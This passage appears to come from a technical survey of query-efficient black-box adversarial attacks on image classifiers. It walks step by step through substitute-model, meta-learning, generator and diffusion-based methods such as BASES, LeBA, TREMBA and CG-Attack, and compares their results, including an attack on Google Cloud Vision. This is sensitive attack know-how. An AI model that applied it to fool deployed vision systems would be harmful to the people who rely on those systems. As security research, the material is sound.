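The substitute saved the largest share of queries on ResNet-50 (61% without tiles), whose architecture is closest to the substitute's. Part of the saving overlaps with that from tiles, since on Inception v3 the substitute cut queries by 43% without tiles but by 29% with them. Adjusting the weight λ also helped, as the attack took 1,021 queries with λ fixed at 0.05 and 1,119 with it fixed at 0.5. The substitute's gradient was most useful at the start of an attack and agreed less with the true gradient as the image changed, so the average λ fell.

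### Using several substitutes

The gradients of different networks are nearly perpendicular, so several substitutes can capture more of the true gradient than one. If five perpendicular gradients each have a cosine of 0.1 with the true gradient, the space they span captures 5% of its squared length, and the best combination of the five has a cosine of 0.22 with it.

*Subspace Attack* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) builds on this idea. It follows the same rounds as Bandits, with two queries each, but the attacker replaces the random direction with the gradient of a randomly chosen substitute at the current image. The running guess therefore moves only along the substitutes' gradients.

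Using one substitute per step takes less computation than combining all five and needs about the same number of queries. Yan and colleagues' attack used a mean of 392 queries with one substitute per step and 389 when it combined the gradients of all five at every step.

A few gradients may still miss the direction the attack needs. The Subspace Attack therefore uses *dropout*. It switches off random parts of the substitute before computing each gradient, so one network yields many directions. The attack raises the share switched off from 5% to 50% as it proceeds. Adding random vectors instead hardly helped.

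The next table shows results for untargeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 WideResNet with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The substitutes were an AlexNet and four VGG networks trained on different sets of images.

| Images used to train the substitutes | Mean queries, no dropout | Failures | Mean queries, dropout | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000, the target's own training set | 59 | 1.4% | 111 | 0.2% |
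| 10,000 others | 239 | 3.2% | 212 | 0.3% |
| 2,000 others | 519 | 9.6% | 392 | 0.3% |

Bandits averaged 713 queries and failed on 1.2% of images. Substitutes trained on only 2,000 images separate from the target's training set beat Bandits, but only if the attack used dropout. Training the substitutes on the target's own training set instead cut the queries by a further factor of 3.5 with dropout, or almost 9 without it.

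The reduction in queries is smaller for targeted attacks. On the same network, the Subspace Attack averaged 4,360 queries and Bandits 5,003, a difference of 13% compared with 45% in the untargeted test. On ImageNet, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05, the Subspace Attack reached the target class on 99.2% of images with a mean of 7,695 queries. Moon and colleagues' block search, which needs no substitute, averaged 7,485 queries with the same perturbation budget, though in a separate test with a higher query limit.

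BASES, the attack of Cai and colleagues, uses the substitutes differently. It never estimates the target model's gradient. Each query is a complete adversarial example made on the substitutes, and the attacker searches only for the best weight to give each of them. With N substitutes, a white-box attack minimises

w₁L₁(x + δ) + w₂L₂(x + δ) + … + w_N L_N(x + δ)

where Lᵢ is the margin loss on substitute i and the weights add up to 1. The attack proceeds as follows:

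1. All weights start at 1/N. The attacker runs PGD on the weighted loss and sends the resulting image to the target model.
2. If it fails, the attacker picks one substitute and makes two new images, one with its weight raised and one with it lowered. The other weights adjust so that the sum stays 1.
3. The attacker queries both images and keeps the weights that gave the lower loss on the target model.
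4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 with the next substitute until an image succeeds or the query budget runs out.

With 20 substitutes, the search covers 20 weights instead of the image's 150,528 dimensions. Using the true gradient of the target's loss with respect to these weights gave similar results to searching them one at a time, so a better search would gain little.

Cai and colleagues tested targeted attacks with an L-infinity budget of 16/255, or about 0.063. BASES had at most 50 queries per image.

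| Target model | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 95.9% | 3.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.4% | 1.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 99.7% | 1.8 |

Other attacks with substitutes, including the generator-based TREMBA, took between 70 and 270 queries and succeeded less often. P-RGF almost never reached the target class within 500 queries. The mean query counts for BASES appear to leave out failed attacks. If each failure on VGG-19 counted as 50 queries, the mean would be about 4.9.

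Much of this success comes from transfer. The first query, which weighted the substitutes equally, reached the target class on 54% of the VGG-19 images, far above the usual rate for a single substitute. The ensemble also included models closely related to each target: VGG-13, a version of VGG-16, DenseNet-161, DenseNet-201 and ResNeXt-101, all trained on ImageNet like the targets. With only four substitutes, success rates were clearly lower.

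Google Cloud Vision was a harder test, since its training data and most of its labels were unknown. BASES changed the top label on 91 of 100 images with an average of 2.9 queries. This attack was untargeted, and any new top label counted as a success, even one that might also describe the image.

### Updating the substitute from the answers

The attacks above keep their substitutes fixed, although every output from the target model also shows where a substitute is wrong. LeBA, the learnable black-box attack of Yang and colleagues, uses these outputs to retrain the substitute during the attack.

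LeBA builds on SimBA in three stages. The first, SimBA+, chooses each pixel with probability proportional to the size of its gradient on the substitute, and blurs each change over neighbouring pixels. SimBA++ also runs the transfer attack TIMI on the substitute, every 20 iterations by default, and continues the search from the result. The full LeBA method also retrains the substitute after every 24 stored answers.

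The retraining has two objectives. The *forward loss* is the squared difference between the probabilities that the substitute and the target model give to the true class. The *backward loss* concerns gradients. Suppose a change Δ lowers the target model's probability for "cat" from 0.554 to 0.508, so its logarithm falls by 0.087. A substitute with the right gradient g_s should predict this fall, up to a scale factor γ:

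g_s·Δ ≈ γ ( log P(after) − log P(before) )

With γ = 3, the right-hand side is −0.26. If the substitute predicts −0.10, LeBA adjusts the substitute's parameters to make the slope along Δ steeper. This requires differentiating a gradient with respect to those parameters, which standard software can do. The attack estimates γ from the average sizes of the two sides in earlier queries.

Yang and colleagues compared the attacks under the same L2 budget of about 16.4, using a ResNet-152 as the substitute for those that needed one. The attacks were untargeted, and the means exclude failed attacks.

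| Attack | Success on Inception v3 | Mean queries, Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA (with blurring) | 97.8% | 875 | 874 | 423 |
| SimBA+ | 98.2% | 725 | 717 | 366 |
| SimBA++ | 99.2% | 296 | 187 | 166 |
| LeBA | 99.4% | 244 | 179 | 146 |
| P-RGF with tiles | 99.0% | 637 | 271 | 393 |
| Subspace Attack | 96.6% | 1,636 | 1,079 | 1,086 |
| Square Attack, no substitute | 99.4% | 352 | 401 | 142 |

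Most of the improvement comes from the transfer attack in SimBA++. Retraining the substitute saved a further 18% of queries on Inception v3 and 5% on ResNet-50. With a VGG-16 as the substitute, retraining saved no queries on Inception v3 (338 with it, 337 without). The retrained substitute still helped on new images, cutting the mean on Inception v3 from 183 queries to 151 on a second set of 1,000 images without further training.

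Substitutes show a much more limited advantage when compared with Square Attack, which doesn't use one. LeBA needed fewer than half as many queries as Square Attack on ResNet-50, which is closely related to LeBA's substitute, but slightly more on VGG-16. The Subspace Attack may have performed poorly because it had to be adapted to an L2 budget, since its original code supported only L-infinity.

### Learning from many models in advance

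LeBA starts with a network trained to classify images. An attacker can instead train a network beforehand to adapt quickly to an unknown target model, an approach called *meta-learning*.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Query-efficient Meta Attack to Deep Neural Networks*, train a network with the structure of an autoencoder to predict a gradient from an image. The attacker creates the training data by running images through several classifiers and computing their gradients. Each classifier is a separate task. In every round, the network trains briefly on each task from the same starting parameters, and the starting parameters then move towards the average of the trained parameters. The network should then be able to adapt to a new classifier from a few examples.

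During the attack, the network predicts the gradient, and the attacker changes only the values with the largest predicted derivatives. At regular intervals, the attacker measures the true derivatives at these positions, using two queries for each as in ZOO, and fine-tunes the network on them. Between these rounds, the attacker needs no queries to estimate the gradient. With 128 positions, however, each round takes 256 queries, more than many attacks need in total.

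Ma, Chen and Yong (2020), in *Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks*, train a network to imitate the target model's scores instead. Their Simulator, a ResNet-34, learns from records of attacks. The attacker first runs Bandits against a collection of known classifiers and stores every query with the resulting logits. One task consists of 100 consecutive pairs of queries from an attack on one classifier. Training then repeats the following loop:

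1. The attacker draws 30 tasks at random.
2. For each task, a copy of the Simulator starts from the current parameters and takes 12 training steps on the first 50 pairs, to reproduce the classifier's logits.
3. The adapted copy predicts the logits for the next 50 pairs, and the mean squared error measures how well it imitates the classifier later in the attack.
4. The original parameters change so as to lower the average of these errors over all 30 tasks. This step takes into account how the 12 training steps depend on the starting parameters.

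The loop therefore rewards parameters that become a good imitation after a little training, even if they imitate no classifier well beforehand.

The attack is Bandits with some of the queries redirected to the Simulator. The first ten iterations send their query pairs to the target model, and the Simulator trains on the 20 outputs. After that, every fifth iteration queries the target model, and the Simulator trains again on the ten latest query pairs. The iterations in between take their scores from the Simulator. Over 100 iterations, the attack sends the target model 56 queries instead of 200.

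The table shows untargeted attacks on two CIFAR-10 networks with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, as measured by Ma and colleagues.

| Attack | Success on PyramidNet | Mean queries | Success on WideResNet-28 | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 86.8% | 1,559 | 74.2% | 1,235 |
| Bandits | 99.6% | 1,015 | 99.4% | 611 |
| P-RGF | 97.3% | 742 | 97.7% | 703 |
| Meta Attack | 90.6% | 3,456 | 92.7% | 2,198 |
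| Simulator | 96.5% | 779 | 98.1% | 466 |

The Simulator used 23–24% fewer queries than Bandits on these networks but also failed more often. The saving is well below the 72% expected from the query schedule alone, so a simulated answer helps the attack much less than a real one. On the WideResNet, the Simulator's 466 queries correspond to roughly 1,100 iterations, compared with about 300 iterations for Bandits. The abstract claims a reduction of several orders of magnitude, but the largest gain over Bandits reported in the text is about a factor of two.

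Another test raises doubts about how much the meta-learning helps. On PyramidNet under an L2 budget, Bandits averaged 151 queries and the Simulator 92. An untrained network used in the Simulator's place, which learned only from the target's answers during the attack, averaged 105, so most of the reduction did not depend on advance training. The task was easy, with a median of 52 queries for both the trained and untrained networks, so advance training may matter more in longer attacks.

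In targeted attacks, using the target model in every third iteration gave a higher success rate than Bandits on the WideResNet (83.1% versus 76.9%) but a lower one on PyramidNet (80.9% versus 84.5%).

Meta Attack did far worse than Bandits in these tests, although Du and colleagues had reported that it needed significantly fewer queries than earlier attacks, including Bandits. Ma and colleagues attribute its poor results to the pixel-by-pixel measurements, which take many queries.

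### What the attacker must already own

None of these query counts includes the preparation. In the experiments, the attacker had the following before the first query:

| Attack | Pretrained networks | Data and training |
|---|---|---|
| P-RGF | one | no further training |
| Subspace Attack | three for ImageNet, five for CIFAR-10 | 75,000 and 2,000 labelled images, respectively, to train them |
| LeBA | one | training continues during the attack |
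| BASES | 20 | no further training, but about 18 seconds of computation per query |
| Meta Attack | three | images and their gradients, to train the gradient predictor |
| Simulator | 14 for CIFAR, 16 for TinyImageNet | training images, recorded attacks and 72 hours on one GPU |

Substitute networks for ImageNet classes are free to download, but most were trained on the same images as the target model, which makes the attack grey-box in NIST's terms. To attack a private classifier with its own classes, the attacker would first have to collect and label images. The Subspace Attack came closest to this situation when it used 2,000 separate images instead of the target's own training data, and it needed several times as many queries.

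Ordinary substitutes are also much less useful against a target model trained on adversarial examples. Ma and colleagues found that P-RGF succeeded on 22.4% of images against such a CIFAR-10 network, exactly the same rate as without a substitute. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) attacked the most robust ImageNet models with BASES and succeeded on only 1.26% of images. Using robust substitutes raised this to 12.55%. The L-infinity budget in these attacks was 4/255, a quarter of the one Cai and colleagues used, so the drop from over 95% is not due to the defences alone.

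## How does a generative network narrow the search?

The attacks described so far change pixels, blocks or fixed patterns. An attacker can instead train a *generator*, a network that turns a list of numbers z, the *latent vector*, into a perturbation or a complete image. The attacker then changes z, sends the resulting image to the target model and uses the scores to choose the next change. The possible values of z make up the *latent space*.

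The NES estimate carries over directly. If G(z) is the perturbation, the loss depends on z through L(z) = f(x + G(z)), and mirrored pairs of random vectors ν give

g = average over pairs of ( L(z + σν) − L(z − σν) ) / 2σ · ν

The noise ν now has as many entries as z rather than as many as the image. Suppose raising one latent number makes the generator add faint stripes across the whole photograph. Two queries then measure how the stripes affect the score, while two queries in ZOO measure the effect of a single colour value. SimBA-DCT also tests whole patterns but takes them from a fixed list. A generator learns its patterns from data and can adapt them to each image.

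### TREMBA: a generator trained on substitutes

*Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding* (Huang and Zhang, 2019) introduced TREMBA, which trains a generator to fool substitute models. The generator's encoder compresses the image into a latent vector, and its decoder turns this vector into a perturbation. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the encoder reduces 150,528 values to 1,568. The decoder's last step maps every output value to between −1 and 1 and multiplies it by ε, so the perturbation stays within the L-infinity budget.

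For untargeted attacks, training minimises

max( Z_y − highest other logit, −κ )

where Z_y is the substitute's logit for the true class on the perturbed image. This is the margin loss with a floor at −κ instead of zero, so training continues after the substitute has made a mistake, until the wrong class leads by κ. A larger κ makes the perturbations more likely to transfer. For targeted attacks, the loss is the highest logit of any other class minus the target class's logit, with the same floor.

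The attack then runs as follows:

1. The encoder computes a latent vector for the new image, and the attacker sends the decoded perturbation to the target model. If it transfers, the attack has used one query.
2. If it fails, the attacker adds random noise to the latent vector, decodes 20 noisy versions and estimates the gradient from their scores.
3. The latent vector moves one step along the estimate. TREMBA uses the estimate itself and not its signs, which Huang and Zhang considered more effective.
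4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the attack succeeds or the query budget runs out.

Huang and Zhang trained the ImageNet generators on four substitutes together: VGG-16, ResNet-18, SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet. The next table shows the results for two target models, VGG-19, which closely resembles one of the substitutes, and MobileNetV2, which does not. The targeted attacks aimed for the class "tench", a fish. To account for different success rates, the mean query counts include each failed attack at the query limit, which was more than 40,000. All the untargeted attacks in the table succeeded on at least 99.8% of images.

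| Attack | VGG-19, targeted | MobileNetV2, targeted | VGG-19, untargeted | MobileNetV2, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 94.9%, mean 12,283 | 97.8%, mean 10,276 | mean 924 | mean 872 |
| Parsimonious | 93.8%, mean 9,767 | 96.9%, mean 8,575 | mean 567 | mean 522 |
| P-RGF from a transferred example | 98.1%, mean 2,262 | 91.6%, mean 10,048 | mean 130 | mean 522 |
| TREMBA | 98.5%, mean 853 | 99.2%, mean 1,210 | mean 88 | mean 61 |

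P-RGF, which follows the substitutes' gradients, came fairly close to TREMBA on VGG-19 but did much worse on MobileNetV2. Huang and Zhang argue that a gradient describes a network only near one image and can mislead, while the generator learns patterns that many networks respond to. The perturbations for "tench" looked like fish scales, and those for bird classes looked like feathers.

The small latent space alone does not explain the saving. AutoZOOM also searches the latent space of an autoencoder, but trains the autoencoder only to reconstruct images. Its targeted attack made VGG-19 classify 25.8% of the images as "tench". When Huang and Zhang shrank AutoZOOM's latent space, its untargeted success rate on VGG-19 fell from 94.2% to 64.4%.

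TREMBA needs a separate generator for each target class, and training took 500 passes through the data. It also works less well against models trained to resist attacks, even when the attacker trains the generator on a similarly defended network. On a defended ImageNet model, it succeeded on about 50% of images, compared with 38.8% for AutoZOOM and 29.7% for NES. In a test of ten images on Google Cloud Vision, TREMBA changed the top label on nine, with an average of 8 queries, while NES changed it on seven, with an average of 245.

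### CG-Attack: learning part of the generator from queries

TREMBA's decoder stays fixed during the attack, so it cannot adjust to differences between the substitutes and the target model. *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposed CG-Attack, which relearns part of the generator for each image.

Its generator is a *conditional normalising flow*, a network that turns simple random noise into perturbations through a series of invertible steps. "Conditional" means that each step also receives the image x. Because the steps are invertible, the attacker can calculate how likely the flow is to produce any given perturbation. For example, a step that doubles every number in a one-dimensional flow spreads the same probability over twice the length, so the density halves. With many dimensions, a determinant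 measures this stretching, and the log-density of a perturbation η is

log P(η | x) = log N(z₀) + sum over all steps of log |det J|

where z₀ is the noise that produces η, N is the standard normal density and J contains the derivatives of the inverse step.

The flow in CG-Attack narrows the search by making some perturbations much more likely than others. Because a flow is invertible, it must have as many inputs as outputs, so it does not reduce the number of dimensions. CG-Attack does that separately, by generating only the low-frequency part of the perturbation.

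To train it, Feng and colleagues define the distribution that the flow should imitate. A perturbation within the budget gets a probability proportional to exp(−λL), where L is the margin loss on a substitute, cut off at zero. All successful perturbations are therefore equally likely and more likely than any failure. With λ = 10, for example, a perturbation that leaves a margin of 0.1 is 0.37 times as likely as a successful one, and a margin of 0.3 reduces this to 0.05. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this distribution and the flow's:

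KL = average of log( P_substitute(η | x) / P_flow(η | x) )

with η drawn from the first distribution. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions agree. The method trains on randomly sampled perturbations, so the attacker doesn't have to make a large collection of adversarial examples first.

During the attack, the input noise is z = μ + σz₀, where μ and σ set the mean and spread of each latent number. The flow keeps the parameters it learned on the substitutes, and only μ and σ are adjusted, using CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that samples a group of candidates and shifts the distribution towards the better ones. The method assumes that flows trained on different classifiers would have similar internal parameters and differ mainly in μ and σ.

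Feng and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 0.03125 and at most 10,000 queries. When attacking one of four networks, they used the other three as substitutes. They ran the test once with the target and substitutes trained on the same data, and once with the target trained on five classes and the substitutes on the other five. The table gives the mean number of queries.

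| Target model | SignHunter, shared data | TREMBA, shared data | CG-Attack, shared data | SignHunter, different classes | TREMBA, different classes | CG-Attack, different classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 135 | 121 | 82 | 138 | 189 | 104 |
| DenseNet | 214 | 126 | 43 | 150 | 175 | 132 |
| VGG | 244 | 126 | 56 | 166 | 226 | 137 |
| PyramidNet | 162 | 82 | 30 | 144 | 168 | 110 |

With shared data, CG-Attack succeeded on at least 99.9% of images and needed a median of one query on every network. Most of the attacks therefore succeeded by transfer alone, before CG-Attack had used the target's scores to update μ or σ.

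When the training classes differed from the target's, CG-Attack still succeeded on at least 98.2% of images, but its lead over SignHunter, which uses no local model, shrank to between 12% and 25%. TREMBA fell behind SignHunter on all four networks. The generators saved the most queries when the attacker had the target's training data.

Targeted attacks with shared data took more queries. CG-Attack averaged 651 to 861 queries to make the networks output "airplane", compared with 827 to 1,432 for SignHunter. Both methods succeeded on nearly every image.

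In untargeted attacks on ImageNet with an L-infinity budget of 0.05, CG-Attack averaged between 77 and 210 queries, compared with 219 to 316 for SignHunter. However, SignHunter succeeded on every image, while CG-Attack succeeded on 97.3% to 100%. Against a defended ImageNet network, CG-Attack succeeded on 63.3% of images with ordinary substitutes and 72.1% with a defended one. SignHunter succeeded on 60.1%, and TREMBA on 51.3% even with the defended substitute.

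### MCG: learning from earlier attacks

In *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) use a generator mainly to start an ordinary query attack. Their Meta Conditional Generator (MCG) is also a conditional flow. They first train it to reproduce perturbations that PGD finds on a substitute, then meta-train it to adapt to a new image in a few steps.

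Meta-training follows the same kind of loop as in Meta Attack, but each task is an image instead of a classifier. A copy of the generator takes four training steps on each of 16 images, using the substitute's margin loss, and the shared parameters φ then change as follows:

φ(next) = φ + β · average of ( φᵢ − φ )

where φᵢ are the parameters after task i and β is the step size.

MCG then goes through three stages for each new image:

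1. The attacker trains the last three layers of the substitute to reproduce the target model's outputs, using the new image and stored results from earlier attacks. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two models' outputs, on both the clean and the perturbed images.
2. The generator takes a few training steps on the new image, using the updated substitute. This stage needs no queries.
3. A perturbation from the generator becomes the starting point for Square Attack, SignHunter or another query attack. The attacker stores the target's answers for later images.

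(Stage 1 needs the target's output for the clean image, but the reported medians of one query leave no room for this extra query.)

The share of images that the first perturbation fools shows how much each part contributes. Yin and colleagues measured it in untargeted attacks on two ImageNet networks, with a ResNet-50 as the substitute:

| Generator | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| trained only on PGD perturbations | 35.2% | 46.1% |
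| with meta-training | 56.8% | 70.0% |
| also adapted to each image | 57.9% | 70.4% |
| also using earlier attacks | 60.1% | 71.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from meta-training, while adapting to each image and learning from earlier attacks together add only about one to three percentage points. Meta-training also introduces the margin loss, which the first version doesn't use, so we can't tell from the table whether learning to adapt matters much. The training and test images also came from the same ten ImageNet classes, which probably helped the generator work on new images.

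The next table compares four query attacks with and without MCG. Every attack had an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. The means include only successful attacks.

| Attack | WideResNet-50, untargeted | Inception v3, untargeted | WideResNet-50, targeted | Inception v3, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 96.5%, mean 2,366 | 95.8%, mean 1,112 | 33.0%, mean 6,138 | 63.3%, mean 4,921 |
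| MCG + NES | 98.4%, mean 1,385 | 96.7%, mean 890 | 37.5%, mean 5,839 | 66.2%, mean 4,688 |
| CG-Attack | 89.6%, mean 323 | 94.1%, mean 251 | 77.8%, mean 2,977 | 91.0%, mean 2,260 |
| MCG + CG-Attack | 99.2%, mean 247 | 97.0%, mean 271 | 79.8%, mean 2,960 | 94.9%, mean 2,272 |
| SignHunter | 100%, mean 116 | 99.4%, mean 178 | 99.4%, mean 1,787 | 100%, mean 1,836 |
| MCG + SignHunter | 100%, mean 63 | 100%, mean 92 | 99.7%, mean 1,428 | 99.7%, mean 1,487 |
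| Square Attack | 100%, mean 136 | 99.4%, mean 211 | 99.7%, mean 1,679 | 99.0%, mean 1,789 |
| MCG + Square Attack | 100%, mean 60 | 100%, mean 124 | 100%, mean 1,149 | 99.7%, mean 1,455 |

MCG reduced Square Attack's queries by 41% to 56% in untargeted attacks and 19% to 32% in targeted ones. Without MCG, CG-Attack needed more queries than SignHunter on both networks and succeeded less often, whereas Feng and colleagues had found that CG-Attack needed fewer queries on average. Yin and colleagues gave CG-Attack one substitute model instead of three, which may explain part of the difference. On a CIFAR-10 PyramidNet, for example, CG-Attack averaged 94 queries in their test and 30 in Feng and colleagues' test.

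A good starting point also helped when the target and substitute had different classes. With a generator trained on CIFAR-10, MCG cut Square Attack's mean query count on a CIFAR-100 ResNet-18 from 104 to 48. MCG made little difference against adversarially trained ImageNet networks, lowering Square Attack's mean from 941 to 865 on one and raising SignHunter's from 931 to 1,058 on another.

### Generators that also learn what images look like

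A step in latent space can produce a large change in pixels, and clipping that change to the perturbation budget may remove much of the step's effect. To avoid this, *DifAttack* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) separates the features that fool classifiers from those that determine an image's appearance.

It trains an autoencoder on pairs of clean and adversarial images. The network splits each image's latent features into a visual part and an adversarial part, and training swaps these parts within the pair. Combining the clean image's visual part with the adversarial image's adversarial part should produce an image that looks like the clean one but fools the substitutes. The opposite combination should look like the adversarial image but be classified correctly. The loss penalises differences in appearance, unintended classifications by the substitutes and errors in reconstructing the original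 images.

During the attack, the visual part stays fixed, and NES searches for a change δ to the input image that yields a useful adversarial part. The attack then projects the result into the perturbation budget. NES subtracts the mean loss of each group of samples, which removes the large constant that mirrored pairs would cancel. Since δ has as many values as the image, DifAttack relies on the autoencoder to make random changes more useful, not on reducing the number of dimensions. Liu, Zhou and colleagues report success on every image in most of their tests and more than 40% fewer queries.

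AdvFlow (Mohaghegh Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2020) uses a normalising flow that models ordinary images. According to Feng and colleagues, the method assumes that adversarial images follow a similar distribution to clean ones, and is designed to make the changes inconspicuous. NES searches the flow's latent space. The flow turns each latent vector into a complete image in one pass, and the attack then projects this image into the perturbation budget.

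In Feng and colleagues' untargeted CIFAR-10 test with shared data, AdvFlow averaged 841 to 1,079 queries, about four to six times as many as SignHunter. In targeted attacks, it averaged 908 to 1,144 queries. That was about a fifth fewer than SignHunter needed on VGG and PyramidNet, about as many on ResNet and about a quarter more on DenseNet. A model of ordinary images contains no information about which changes fool a classifier, so the attack has to get it from the target's scores.

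This also makes AdvFlow less dependent on a good substitute. When Yin and colleagues trained TREMBA with only a ResNet-50 as the substitute, its targeted success rate was 91.1% on VGG-16 but 13.3% on Inception v3. AdvFlow reached 81.6% on VGG-16 and 81.8% on Inception v3. But it averaged 3,734 queries on Inception v3, twice as many as Square Attack, which succeeded on 99.0% of the images.

### Attacking between denoising steps

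A *diffusion model* creates images by removing noise in many small steps. The 2026 attack by Chen and colleagues uses Stable Diffusion 2.0, which works on a compressed version of an image, called its latents, and turns them into pixels at the end. At each step, the model predicts the noise e in the current latents x_t and uses it to estimate the clean latents:

x̂ = ( x_t − √(1 − a_t) · e ) / √a_t

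Here a_t is close to 0 when the latents are mostly noise and close to 1 when they are almost clean. The next latents combine this estimate with a smaller amount of the predicted noise:

x_(t−1) = √a_(t−1) · x̂ + √(1 − a_(t−1)) · e

Chen and colleagues run a score-based attack between these steps:

1. They run the last five of 20 denoising steps backwards on the original photograph. This gives noisy latents from which the model can approximately reconstruct it.
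2. A score-based attack changes each latent number by at most 0.1, using up to 60 or 120 queries. It decodes the candidates into images and tries to raise the probability of the strongest wrong class.
3. The model carries out one denoising step, using a text prompt that names the original class.
4. The attack and the denoising alternate until the five steps are complete, and a final round of the attack follows.

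The six rounds use up to 360 or 720 queries per image. A round ends as soon as the target model misclassifies a candidate, but denoising then continues and may restore the original label. In a simplified example with points in two dimensions, each denoising step pulled the point back towards its original class, and the attack fooled the classifier in only 10 of 100 runs.

#### Two ways of guiding the denoising

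Chen and colleagues therefore also change the condition that guides the denoising. A diffusion model can predict the noise with and without a prompt, and the difference between the two predictions points towards images that match the prompt. *Adaptive-target guidance* adds a second such difference, for the target model's current runner-up class:

e = e(none) + w · [ e(original) − e(none) ] + s · [ e(runner-up) − e(none) ]

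When the classifier ranks "dog" second for the cat photograph, the model denoises towards "cat" with weight w and towards "dog" with weight s. Finding the second-ranked class takes one query per step. In the two-dimensional example, this guidance raised the number of successful runs from 10 to 100.

*Target-search guidance* looks for a small change to the original prompt instead. The prompt enters the model as a list of numbers, so the attacker can use ZO-signSGD to estimate how these numbers affect the target's scores. With 60 random directions, this takes 61 queries per step. The attacker then moves each number up or down by the same amount, depending on the sign of its estimated effect, while keeping the prompt close to the original. The method succeeded in 49 of the 100 runs.

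The next table shows the average accuracy of eleven ImageNet classifiers after the attacks. Their average accuracy before the attacks was 89.4%. Adaptive-target guidance uses s = 2.5, the stronger of two settings.

| Attack in latent space | No guidance, 360 queries | No guidance, 720 queries | Adaptive-target, 365 queries | Target-search, 665 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-signSGD | 21.3% | 12.1% | 11.7% | 15.4% |
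| NES | 24.2% | 12.6% | 13.6% | 16.3% |
| SignHunter | 22.5% | 14.3% | 13.0% | 13.2% |
| Bandits | 26.6% | 16.7% | 15.1% | 18.2% |
| Square Attack | 37.7% | 24.1% | 24.7% | 22.4% |
| SimBA | 79.6% | 70.8% | 65.9% | 55.0% |

APA-GC, the best transfer attack in the comparison, reduced average accuracy to 17.7%. Without guidance, none of the six latent attacks did better with 360 queries, but four did with 720. APA-GC sends no queries to the target model while generating its examples, so the comparison shows how much querying helps but not which attack uses queries more efficiently.

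Square Attack is very effective on pixels but did much worse than NES here. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the small number of queries per round, which favours attacks that change all the latent numbers at once, unlike SimBA, which changes only one at a time.

On the photographs, guidance mattered less than in the two-dimensional example. When the latents were unchanged, a ResNet-50 kept 85.2% accuracy under adaptive-target guidance and 67.9% under target-search guidance. Changing the latents without guidance lowered its accuracy to 20.8%.

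#### The cost to image quality

Chen and colleagues measured image quality mainly with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. The clean photographs scored 57.8, the unguided ZO-signSGD attack about 59.5 and APA-GC 72.0. Adaptive-target guidance raised the FID by 2.1 to 4.5 points at its weaker setting and by 5.4 to 9.3 at its stronger one, while target-search guidance raised it by at most 0.7.

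However, target-search guidance uses nearly twice as many queries as an unguided attack with 60 queries per round. When the totals were similar, ZO-signSGD, NES and Bandits did better if all the queries were used on the latents, while SignHunter, Square Attack and SimBA did better if some were used on the prompt.

Image statistics cannot show whether the original label still fits. If guidance towards "dog" makes a cat look like a dog, the classifier's new label may be correct. This is a particular concern with adaptive-target guidance, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge can introduce features of the competing class.

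### Why attacks without a norm limit need a separate comparison

The diffusion attack limits how far the latents may move in each round but not how much the pixels may change overall, and its images often exceed the usual budgets. With 720 queries, the ZO-signSGD version had an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 23.3 decibels. On a colour scale from 0 to 1, this corresponds to a typical change of about 0.07 per colour value, or an L2 size of about 27 for a 224-by-224-pixel image. The Square Attack tests on Inception v3 allowed at most 0.05 per colour value or an L2 size of 5.

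Much of the change seems to come from compressing and reconstructing the image rather than from the attack. The SimBA version altered few latent numbers and fooled few classifiers, yet it still had a ratio of only 24.5 decibels, or a typical change of 0.06. Small shifts in texture or edges can add up to a large norm even if a person barely notices them, so the usual budget would reject many images for harmless differences.

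The success figures don't measure the same task either. If images that were already misclassified stay misclassified, a fall in accuracy from 89.4% to 12.1% corresponds to a success rate of about 86%. Square Attack reached 99.7% on Inception v3 under a much stricter limit on the change to each image, but it could use up to 10,000 queries. A direct comparison would need the same images and query budget, and either the same norm limit or people to judge whether each image still shows its original class.

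The missing norm limit also makes results on defended models harder to interpret. Against four adversarially trained networks, the unguided attack lowered average accuracy from 83.2% to 9.6% with 720 queries. Adversarial training usually prepares a network for small changes within a norm limit, so it may offer little protection against larger changes like these.

### When the generator cannot produce the perturbation

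A generator's *range* is the set of outputs it can produce. If no latent vector gives a successful perturbation, further queries cannot help, even if one exists in pixel space within the same perturbation budget. A fixed low-frequency subspace has the same problem, but a generator's range is harder to check because it depends on the training data and the substitute models.

TREMBA's targeted attack on Inception v3 may be an example. It succeeded on 13.3% of images with one substitute model. Square Attack succeeded on 99.0% with the same perturbation budget, so successful perturbations existed for nearly every image. However, TREMBA's successful attacks used a median of 9,433 queries, close to the limit of 10,000, so some of the failed attacks might have succeeded with more queries. A generator can slow the search without ruling out success if the useful perturbations lie far from where the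 search starts.

A flow has a somewhat different weakness. Because it is invertible, almost any perturbation in the space it covers has a corresponding latent vector, but the search may be very unlikely to reach that vector. CG-Attack can use queries to shift the mean and spread of its search distribution towards such vectors, but this doesn't add the high frequencies that its search space leaves out.

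MCG lets the attacker avoid both limits by using the generator for the first perturbation and then searching the pixels directly. On Inception v3, MCG followed by CG-Attack, which searches within the flow, reached the target class on 94.9% of images, with a mean of 2,272 queries. MCG followed by Square Attack, which searches the pixels, reached it on 99.7%, with a mean of 1,455.

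## How can a generator train a substitute without real data?

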